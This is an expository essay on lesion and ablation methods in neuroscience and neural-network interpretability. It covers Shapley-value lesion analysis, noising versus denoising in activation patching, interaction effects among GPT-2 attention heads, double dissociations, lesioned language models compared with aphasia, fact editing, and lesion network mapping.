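Suppose a researcher removes every part of a network and puts the parts back one by one, in random order, measuring performance after each step. The change when part $i$ goes back is its contribution for that order. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders:

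$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that are restored before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the parts in $S$ are intact. Two parts with interchangeable roles get the same value, and a part that never affects performance gets zero. The values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every part removed, whereas the effects of single lesions generally don't add up to that difference.

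The idea of scoring parts by combined lesions is about twenty years old. An early version, in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, assigned each neuron in a simulated agent the contribution that best predicted the agent's performance after several simultaneous lesions. The predictions were significantly better than those from single lesions. The Shapley version followed in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, and *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applied it to lesion and inactivation experiments on attention in cats.

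In the Space Invaders network, the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among neurons and the self-connection first among connections. It gave the connection from −4 to 0 a large negative value, meaning that on average the network did better without it, whereas single lesions had given that connection hardly any importance. Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activity. This agreed with how much the lesion harmed performance, but not with the Shapley values. Checking a lesion result against a second single-lesion measure can therefore be misleading, because neither measure can show what happens when two parts are missing.

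They conclude that single lesions gave biased results, but the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly measured the effect of removing it from an otherwise intact network. The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the parts can be put back. Neuron 0 goes back last in only 1/19 of the orders, so the effect of removing it from the intact network gets a weight of 1/19. All the other measurements come from networks that have already lost something else. The freezing explanation accounts well for the values of the two connections, but less well for the top rank of neuron 0, because removing the neuron always removes both connections. Its high value must come from networks with other damage, in which neuron 0 was more useful.

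Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight blocks called "experts", and a router chooses which of them process each token. Removing one expert in an early layer cut average accuracy across the test tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, where the model scored about 65%, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-valued expert lowered it by about as much. These results show that the method works on a large model and that the ranking is informative. They are weaker evidence that removing experts in combination was necessary, since an ordinary ablation would also have found an expert that does so much damage when removed alone.

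### Three circuits with two parts

A circuit with two parts, A and B, shows what an average over combinations can and cannot reveal. Let performance be 1 if the circuit works and 0 if it fails. An OR circuit works if at least one part is intact, and an AND circuit needs both. The third row of the table is an idealised Sprague effect, in which A is the visual cortex and B is the colliculus on the other side.

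| Circuit | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Effect of ablating A, B | Shapley value of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Sprague | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | ½, −½ |

In the OR circuit, A contributes 1 if it is restored first and 0 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is ½. In the AND circuit, it contributes 0 if first and 1 if second, which again gives ½. Single ablation makes the parts of the OR circuit look useless and counts the AND circuit's one unit of performance twice. Shapley values add up to the correct total in both circuits, but they don't distinguish one circuit from the other.

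The difference shows up only in a separate interaction term,

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is −1 for the OR circuit and +1 for the AND circuit. A negative result means that the parts duplicate each other, and a positive one means that together they contribute more than the sum of what each adds alone. For the Sprague circuit it is also +1. This fits the Space Invaders network, where the strongest positive interaction was between the self-connection and the input from −4.

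*Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* (2016) analysed experiments on the parietal cortex and colliculus of both hemispheres in cats. The two areas in the right hemisphere had positive Shapley values for turning towards something on the left, and the two in the left hemisphere had negative values. The interactions were negative within each hemisphere and positive between the hemispheres.

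### What noising measures

Activation patching usually changes one component at a time too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues work out exactly how the result depends on the rest of the network. Let $Y(r, c)$ be the score when the rest of the network runs on input $r$ and the patched component takes its activation from input $c$. The value 1 means the clean input, and 0 means the counterfactual input. Three quantities follow.

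$$\text{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what noising measures: how much the score drops when only this component loses its clean activation. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what denoising measures: how much the score rises when only this component has its clean activation. INT is the interaction effect, the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of everything else. Adding the second and third lines gives the first, so

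$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

(The names are not standard. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for what is here the PIE.)

Now let A be the component and B the rest of the network. The last row describes a circuit that adds its two parts.

| Circuit | $Y(1,1)$ | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(0,1)$ | $Y(0,0)$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
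| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses A in the OR circuit and denoising misses it in the AND circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out. With only two parts, the Shapley value is the average of NIE and PIE, which is why it was ½ in both cases. Noising and denoising agree only when the parts' effects add.

### Why the residual stream causes interactions

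Interactions are common in transformers, even though transformers are full of additions. A head adds its output to the residual stream, and everything else in the stream travels past the head unchanged, by a route that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the bypass. Patching the head leaves the bypass on its original input, and later layers then receive the sum of the patched output and the bypass. If those layers only added and scaled, the head's effect would be the same whatever the bypass carried. But they also contain attention, normalisation and neurons with thresholds, so the effect can depend on the bypass. For example, a single neuron that computes $\max(0,\ m + b - 1)$, where the head supplies $m$ and the bypass $b$, each 0 or 1, is an AND circuit, because it is active only when both are 1.

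How large the interaction gets depends on how much the inputs differ and how sharply the later computation bends. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. For smooth networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. Suppose the stream is a single number and the score is its square, so that the second derivative is always 2. If the component and the bypass each change by 1, the interaction is 2. If each changes by 0.1, it is 0.02.

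The interaction disappears if either the component or the bypass is the same on both inputs, or if their effects on the score are additive. The effects are often additive in transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test their methods. Of 129 such models in one collection, 99 had practically no interaction for any component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore warn that a method can do well on these models without being tested on the difficulty that a trained model would present.

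In trained models, they compared how noising and denoising rank the attention heads, using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Model and task | What differs in the counterfactual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
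| GPT-2 medium, IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

The correlation fell as the two sentences became less alike, as expected from the formula. The lowest value, 0.10, came from GPT-2 XL on a task about which of two years is later. These correlations cover every head in the model. Many heads hardly matter, and their order may be close to arbitrary, so 0.15 may overstate the disagreement about the important heads.

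Using only closely matched sentences hides components. When noising in GPT-2 small uses swapped names, none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks in the top 26. One of them ranks second when the names are unrelated.

### The IOI heads again

The important heads in GPT-2 small change rank substantially depending on whether they are restored or removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences, each with a counterfactual containing unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 in the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction, which is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, was therefore −2.281. Self-repair probably accounts for much of this gap.

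Denoising also misses some heads. Nine heads help detect which name occurs twice. Noising ranked all nine in its top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. Restoring one of these heads in the counterfactual run can have very little effect, because that sentence has no repeated name and doesn't contain the right answer for a name mover to copy. Leaving the interaction out of the measurement therefore changes which heads are missed, without making the ranking cleaner.

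INT describes how one head interacts with everything else together. To find out which heads interact with which, a researcher has to ablate them in pairs or groups. For heads A and B, the *cross-interaction* is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each. It is positive if each head matters more once the other is gone. (The sign is the opposite of INT's. An OR pair has a cross-interaction of +1 and an AND pair −1.)

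This measure separated two kinds of head among those that Wang and colleagues had called backup name movers. Some behave as the name suggests. Ablating head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after the name movers are ablated. Ablating head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone. But for 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, ablating the name movers changed their effect by at most 0.02. These heads have a negative INT, so they overlap with some other component, but apparently not with the name movers. The backup heads' combined direct contribution did grow in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but a head's own output can grow without its removal having a larger effect, because other components can compensate.

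Ablating the circuit's 26 heads, by replacing their activations with those from the counterfactual sentence, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads in the same way lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated.

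The second lesion partly reverses the effect of the first, as in Sprague's cats, though the reason may be less mysterious. Only attention heads carry information between words. If every head has its activation from the counterfactual sentence, the final position computes what it would have computed on that sentence, so its output should not particularly favour either of the original names. If only the circuit's heads are replaced, the other heads still respond to the original sentence, and without the circuit they push the output towards the wrong name. A circuit can therefore look more important than the whole set of heads that contains it.

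### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large INT is a sign that a head's measured importance depends on the choice of sentences, and that ranking heads one by one may miss part of the mechanism. If INT is near zero, noising and denoising give nearly the same result, so the direction of patching is less of a concern. The check needs only one additional patched run for each component and pair of sentences.

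The sign of INT also gives some information about a head's role. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and the backups most like them had negative interactions. The heads that detect repetition had positive ones, but so did the negative name movers, which harm performance on the task. Pairwise tests revealed the difference between these two groups. A head that detects repetition matters less once one of the middle heads that steer attention is gone, because nothing is left to use its signal. The negative name movers did about half as much harm after the team ablated head 8.6, one of those same middle heads, so INT alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs only because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups by ablating them in combination. It is less clear how much INT would reveal about a model that nobody has studied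 in this way.

An INT near zero also does not guarantee that a component acts alone. Positive and negative interactions with different components could cancel out.

### The cost of testing combinations

A network with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible combinations of ablations. For the 19 neurons of the Space Invaders network, that is about half a million, which is manageable. For its 51 connections it is about $2 \times 10^{15}$, and for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of removal. This required around 70,000 different lesions, and the network played 16 games with each.

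Sampling scales reasonably well. Removing 144 heads one by one in a random order takes about 144 runs, so 1,000 orders would take 144,000 runs per sentence, which is manageable for a small model. But sampling estimates averages and can easily miss a rare combination that matters. Most of the sampled networks would also be missing a large share of their heads, which moves their internal states far from the natural distribution.

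Testing every pair of heads is another compromise. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Ablating pairs is enough to expose an OR circuit with two parts, but if any one of three heads is sufficient, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and only removing all three reveals them. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this search by first working out what the heads did and then ablating heads with the same function as a group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest automating that grouping, perhaps with AI agents, but accept that a guarantee would still require the full search.

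Neuroscientists have far fewer combinations to work with. The cat study covered only four areas, which have 16 possible combinations, and its analysis still had to predict how the animals would have performed in some of them. In stroke studies, researchers treat each patient's undamaged regions as one combination. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* used 272 patients to estimate how much 150 regions and fibre tracts contribute to movement. It found that a few tracts carrying motor signals out of the cortex accounted for most of the total, which is anatomically plausible. But 272 patients are a tiny sample of the $2^{150}$ possible combinations, and the sample isn't random, because areas that share a blood supply tend to be damaged together.

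## Does a deficit reveal what the missing part does?

If an experimenter removes exactly one part and nothing compensates for it, the deficit shows how the system behaves without that part. Inferring what the part did while it was there is a further step, and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued around 1960 that this step is a mistake.

Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, Gregory complains that many neurologists reason this way when a symptom appears after an operation, concluding that the missing tissue had prevented it. He argues that a radio with a part missing is a different machine, in which all the remaining parts work under new conditions.

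Suppose a radio's amplifier multiplies its input by 100, and a fraction $f$ of the output leaks back to the input. Each trip round this loop multiplies the strength of a stray sound by $100f$. One component keeps the supply voltage steady for the whole radio, and this happens to hold $f$ at 0.001, so the sound shrinks to a tenth of its strength on each trip and dies away. Without the component, $f$ rises to 0.02, the sound doubles in strength on each trip, and the radio howls. Nobody could work out from the howl that the component had steadied the voltage, because many other faults would make the same noise.

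Inferring what a part does from the deficit its loss causes is unreliable, but the conclusion is sometimes true. In the Space Invaders network, the self-connection whose loss made the player freeze did act as a brake, though Fakhar and Hilgetag could tell only by examining the neuron's connections and activity. Gregory also accepted localisation in a very broad sense, with vision in one part of the brain and memory in another.

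### A lesion for every transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the inference on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

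| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

If a part's function is whatever fails when the part is removed, the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors form simple, general circuits such as adders, and no transistor is specific to a game. Some lesions presumably stopped only one game because its program used an operation at the start that the other two didn't. Imprecise lesions can't explain the error, because the simulation is deterministic, its wiring is fully known, and each lesion directly affected only one transistor.

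Jonas and Kording describe their lesions as removing transistors, but their simulation forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. In Li and Janson's terms, this could spoof as well as delete. A transistor stuck on can hold a shared wire at one value and so disable circuits that would have worked without that transistor. Some of the 1,560 transistors may therefore look more essential than they are. Leaving the transistors stuck off instead might change the counts, but it would not make any of them specific to Donkey Kong.

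The test of behaviour was also crude. A game counted as working if its first frame appeared, because the simulation was too slow for real play and could not take joystick input. A transistor that mattered only later in the game would have counted as unnecessary. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because behaviours that depend on only one process are extremely hard to find.

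A more basic objection is that brains differ from chips. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain is in many ways far more specialised than the 6502, but see little reason to expect the methods to work any better on it. This reply is not very convincing. Engineers design a general-purpose processor to run any program, so it is close to the worst place to look for parts dedicated to one game. Trained networks sometimes contain dedicated parts, such as the car detector in InceptionV1, so these networks may be a fairer test. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* proposes using artificial neural networks to evaluate the tools of neuroscience.

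Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude from the chip that researchers should lesion parts in combination. But even a Shapley value for every transistor would only rank the transistors by importance to each game, without revealing that some of them form an adder. Jonas and Kording want to describe a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for an engineer to build a replacement. By that standard, even knocking out the whole graphics chip and losing the picture would not be enough to understand it.

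### One score, several lost abilities

Researchers who study animals also rely on simple measures of behaviour. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe nearly misreading one such measure. One of them activated mossy cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, with a drug that acts on an added receptor. The mice were less aggressive towards intruders than control mice, which suggested that mossy cells inhibit aggression. But neurons throughout the hippocampus, including many without the receptor, then showed a marker of recent activity in a pattern common after seizures. Video showed that some of the mice had mild seizures during the encounters, which had probably interrupted the fighting.

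A single score can have many such explanations. If a rat presses a lever for cocaine less often after a manipulation, it may be less motivated, less attentive, or affected differently by the drug. The explanation researchers choose can depend on where they intervened. According to Lewis and colleagues, when a manipulation changes how much animals freeze at a signal for an electric shock, researchers who manipulated the hippocampus typically attribute the change to memory, while those who manipulated the amygdala often attribute it to fear. Lewis and colleagues call this reasoning the fallacy of the converse. If a circuit controls aggression, manipulating it will change aggression, but a change in aggression does not show that the circuit controls it.

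They recommend reporting what the animals did separately from any interpretation, testing several behaviours, and watching the animals. In one of their experiments, some animals clung to the wall to escape an electrified floor, and an automatic measure of immobility would probably have counted them as frozen with fear.

Scores for language models can be just as ambiguous. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of those in the model, that seemed to encode grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Disabling them changed the category of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The chosen neurons clearly affect the next word more, but a word from a different category can still be grammatical. After "She bought a", both the noun "car" and the adjective "red"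 are good English. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model lost its grammar or only produced a different grammatical continuation.

### Double dissociations and the locality assumption

A double dissociation can rule out a general loss. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on one capacity, and a patient with an amount $r$ of it left scores $f_A(r)$ and $f_B(r)$. Neither score falls as $r$ rises. If patient 1 has more capacity left than patient 2, then

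$$f_A(r_1) \geq f_A(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f_B(r_1) \geq f_B(r_2).$$

Testing whether a single capacity explains two patients' scores requires comparing the patients on the same task. If both scores depend only on one capacity, and more of it never lowers a score, then a patient 1 who has more of it than patient 2 cannot do worse on either task. A single capacity therefore cannot explain the result if patient 1 scores 90 on A and 40 on B, while patient 2 scores 40 on A and 90 on B. It could explain scores of 90 and 70 for patient 1 and 30 and 50 for patient 2, because patient 1 scores higher on both tasks, even though each patient is better at a different task.

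Researchers often then conclude that one damaged part handles A and the other handles B. This conclusion can be badly wrong. In the processor, any two of the 186 transistors form a perfect double dissociation if they stop different games. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that a double dissociation still consists of lesions made one at a time, so it can miss the same interactions that single lesions miss.

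The conclusion also assumes that the two patients' brains were organised alike before the damage, and that the undamaged parts went on working as before. In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah named the second assumption the locality assumption and argued that it is often false, because parts of the brain interact. One of her examples was patients who know much less about living things than about objects such as tools, and who therefore seem to have lost a store of knowledge about living things. Farah and James McClelland had built a network with no such store. Some of its units represented what things look like and others what they are for, and its knowledge of living things depended more on the visual units. Damaging the visual units impaired the network's knowledge of living things, including the knowledge held in the undamaged units, which had relied on support from the visual ones.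 Locality also fails for the finches' HVC and the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

In 1995 David Plaut analysed a double dissociation in a model of reading that he and Tim Shallice had built. The network converts a word's letters into an approximate meaning, and a set of clean-up units then moves that meaning towards the exact one. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more, because they have richer meanings in the network and relied more on the clean-up units. Patients with brain damage show both patterns too. Both kinds of word used all of the same machinery in the network, so it would be a mistake to infer from the double dissociation that each kind had its own store.

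Plaut also compared many lesions that had the same size and location and differed only in the connections he happened to remove. Their effects varied so much that he warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

Cognitive neuropsychologists could reply in several ways. Shallice had argued in the 1980s that a double dissociation is evidence of specialisation, and that separate modules are only one kind of specialisation. Plaut's network fits this view, since its two sets of connections have different roles. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that double dissociations in fully distributed networks tend to result from small size, and disappear once a network has enough units that no single one matters much. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies, answering a later critique, pointed out that data never logically guarantee a theory in any science. They held that a double dissociation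 supports separate modules if these are the best available explanation.

That seems right, but the conclusion then depends on which alternatives anyone has thought of. Before Plaut and Shallice built their network, two stores might well have looked like the best explanation. A double dissociation is good evidence that two parts contribute different things, but much weaker evidence about what either one contributes.

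### Language models as patients

Researchers have recently begun to study language models much as neuropsychologists study patients. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a standard method for finding the brain's language areas, which looks for places that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They found units that respond this way in 18 models. Ablating these units severely impaired the models' language, while ablating random units did not.

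The ablated models produced gibberish. In a news article for the Swiss university EPFL (Peterse, 2025), team member Martin Schrimpf compares this result to a stroke that destroys language and spares everything else, but he adds that the team did not test whether the models' other abilities survived. The experiment therefore did not establish even a single dissociation. Testing those abilities would be difficult, because a model that can only produce gibberish has no obvious way to give the answer to a sum.

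In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make the same criticism about selectivity, and suspect that zero ablation may have disabled a few neurons with unusually large activations. For each of ten tasks in five models, they instead looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Five of the tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as recalling a capital city.

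If the models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for the formal tasks should have shared many connections, but they shared few. The median overlap, meaning shared connections as a fraction of all those in either circuit, was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when a circuit from one group ran a task from the other. So there is some separation by ability but little by location. Hanna and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed.

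In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found the 1% of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Ablating these units lowered accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. The units therefore help with grammar, though the models keep most of the ability without them. The study also found no significant relation between how consistently a phenomenon activated the same units and how much ablating them lowered accuracy, so a consistent response was a poor guide to importance.

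*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough comparison with patients who have aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. Earlier that year, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* had reported that lesions designed to reproduce a particular type of aphasia caused more systematic, aphasia-like deficits than random lesions of the same size. Roll and colleagues tested whether this resemblance held across a full list of symptoms.

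The study used five models of about a billion parameters each and made 2,528 lesions in all. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The models then answered 20 prompts from a test based on a clinical aphasia battery, and another language model scored each answer for symptoms such as unclear meaning or missing function words. The same scoring model also scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia.

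| Symptom | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a subset marked by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, which gives the earlier result some support, but Roll and colleagues found that the differences far outweighed the similarities. Some of the looping probably occurred because they always chose the most likely next token when generating text, which they acknowledge can amplify repetition.

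Their results are weaker evidence of what the damaged parts normally do. Attention lesions caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of answers and MLP lesions in 59.4%, but the mix of symptoms differed reliably, with more vague content and drifting off topic after MLP lesions. Replacing the weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results. Early lesions mostly disturbed meaning and grammar, while symptoms resembling false starts and mispronunciations peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the network.

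An early lesion also gives all the later layers a damaged input, so the loss of meaning could arise anywhere downstream. Concluding that early layers handle meaning would require assuming locality. Roll and colleagues treat a symptom profile as the result of a stress test, not as a description of a component's normal function.

A closer match to patients would not settle the question either. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) lesioned a model that accepts images and text and asked it to name pictures. Particular lesions reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. The main exception was formal paraphasias, which are real words that sound like the right one, such as "cap" for "cat". These were much rarer in the model than in the patients who made them most. The match is impressive, but it covers only one task, and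 Plaut's network also reproduced patients' errors. If different kinds of damage can produce the same profile, a model that matches a patient's profile may not be damaged in the same way as the patient.

### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be stored

A researcher can test a conclusion about where a function is located by using it to decide where to intervene. If a fact is stored in a certain layer, that layer should be the best place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

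They located facts with causal tracing, the method in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence and then restored parts of the network. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. They tried this at nine different layers. If the false answer's probability was $p$ before the edit and $p^*$ after it, the edit scored

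$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p},$$

so an edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scored 0.75.

Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked, although edits should have worked best on the facts that tracing placed in the edited layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

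These percentages slightly overstate the case. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model produce the right answer from a noised subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment.

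Without rejecting causal tracing, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer can override what several others have contributed. Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant pathways gives one way this could happen. On this account, tracing shows where the network carries a fact, and editing shows where a change would alter the output. These places can differ, just as turning down the volume on a howling radio will quiet it even if the fault is elsewhere.

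This weakens a common check. Many studies have edited a component and taken the expected change in behaviour as evidence that the component holds a particular function. The claim that a given layer of GPT-J stores a fact would have passed this check for almost any layer.

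## How much damage would any disturbance of the same size do?

A drop in performance, like a successful edit, can be a poor guide to a component's role. If ablating a component lowers accuracy by one point, and an equally large random disturbance at the same place does too, the drop may have little to do with what the component computes. Researchers need a comparison to interpret the drop, and different comparisons rule out different explanations.

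### Sham controls

Animal experimenters use sham controls, which reproduce the disturbance of an intervention without its intended effect. In sham surgery, the animal goes through the anaesthetic, the opening of the skull and the recovery, but the surgeon removes no brain tissue. Suppose a lesioned rat makes 30 errors in a maze, a sham-operated rat 12 and an untouched rat 10. The operation then accounts for about 2 of the 20 extra errors, and the missing tissue for the other 18. (This subtraction assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

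An injection needs a different sham, usually the same volume of an inert liquid. In Otchy and colleagues' experiments, injecting salt solution into the motor cortex did not disturb the rats' lever sequences, so the needle and the added fluid cannot explain the effect of muscimol. For optogenetics, the usual sham is to shine the light in animals without the light-sensitive protein, which reveals any effects of heat from the light.

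These shams cannot show that the *place* of the damage matters, since losing any piece of brain might make an animal slower or less attentive. To test whether place matters, experimenters make a lesion of about the same size elsewhere, as Quintana and colleagues did when they removed a touch area instead of V1. Shams also cannot reveal remote effects. Muscimol in Nif disabled the finches' HVC by silencing Nif, which an inert injection would not have done.

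### Lashley's rats

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), the psychologist Karl Lashley described removing different amounts of cortex from rats and testing them in mazes. The more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made, and the location of the loss seemed to matter much less. Lashley used the term "mass action" for the effect of size, and "equipotentiality" for the apparent ability of one part of the cortex to do the work of another. He did not extend these ideas to every task, and accepted that rats need visual cortex to tell patterns apart.

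Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by several senses. If four brain areas each handled one kind of cue, and each loss added five errors, destroying any three would add fifteen. An experimenter would find that the number of errors depended on how many areas were destroyed, not on which ones, even though each area had its own fixed job. Lashley later replied by removing the visual cortex of rats that were already blind. They still got worse at the maze, so the loss of sight could not be the whole explanation.

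Hunter's objection still applies to any task that draws on many abilities, because a larger lesion will probably damage more of them. Researchers who study strokes often adjust for lesion size statistically, but this doesn't always help. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested several methods on models in which the true contribution of each area was known. Methods that analyzed one area at a time produced substantial contributions for several areas when only one mattered, even after adjusting for lesion size. Methods that analyzed all areas together, including Shapley analysis, were more accurate.

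### The same network for every condition?

Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places. Researchers use lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, to look for a brain network that these lesions share. They mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain, then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to find other areas whose activity rises and falls with activity at that location. They then combine the results across patients. More than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on such maps, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

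In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026), published in *Nature Neuroscience* in January, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued that the method returns largely the same networks whatever lesions go in. Let $C$ be the table of correlations between all pairs of regions in the healthy brains. If each of $S$ patients has a lesion in a single region $i_s$, the map's value at region $r$ is essentially

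$$\text{map}(r) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} C_{i_s,\,r}.$$

So the method picks one row of the table for each patient and averages those rows. The more widely the lesions are scattered, the closer this average gets to the average of all the rows, which shows only how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole (its degree).

Suppose a hub region has a correlation of 0.6 with each of regions 1 to 4, which correlate at only 0.1 with one another. One condition has lesions in regions 1 and 2, and another has lesions in regions 3 and 4. The hub scores 0.6 on both maps, and no other undamaged region scores above 0.1. The two conditions therefore appear to share a network centred on the hub, although they have no lesion site in common.

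With 10 scattered lesions, the maps already had a correlation above 0.44 with the degree pattern, and with 20 to 25, a typical number for such studies, it was above 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues then replaced the real inputs with random ones:

| What they changed | Condition | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated the lesions to random places on the cortex | Disrupted sense of agency | 0.75 (median of 1,000 runs) |
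| Put lesions at completely random locations | Disrupted sense of agency | 0.84 (median of 1,000 runs) |
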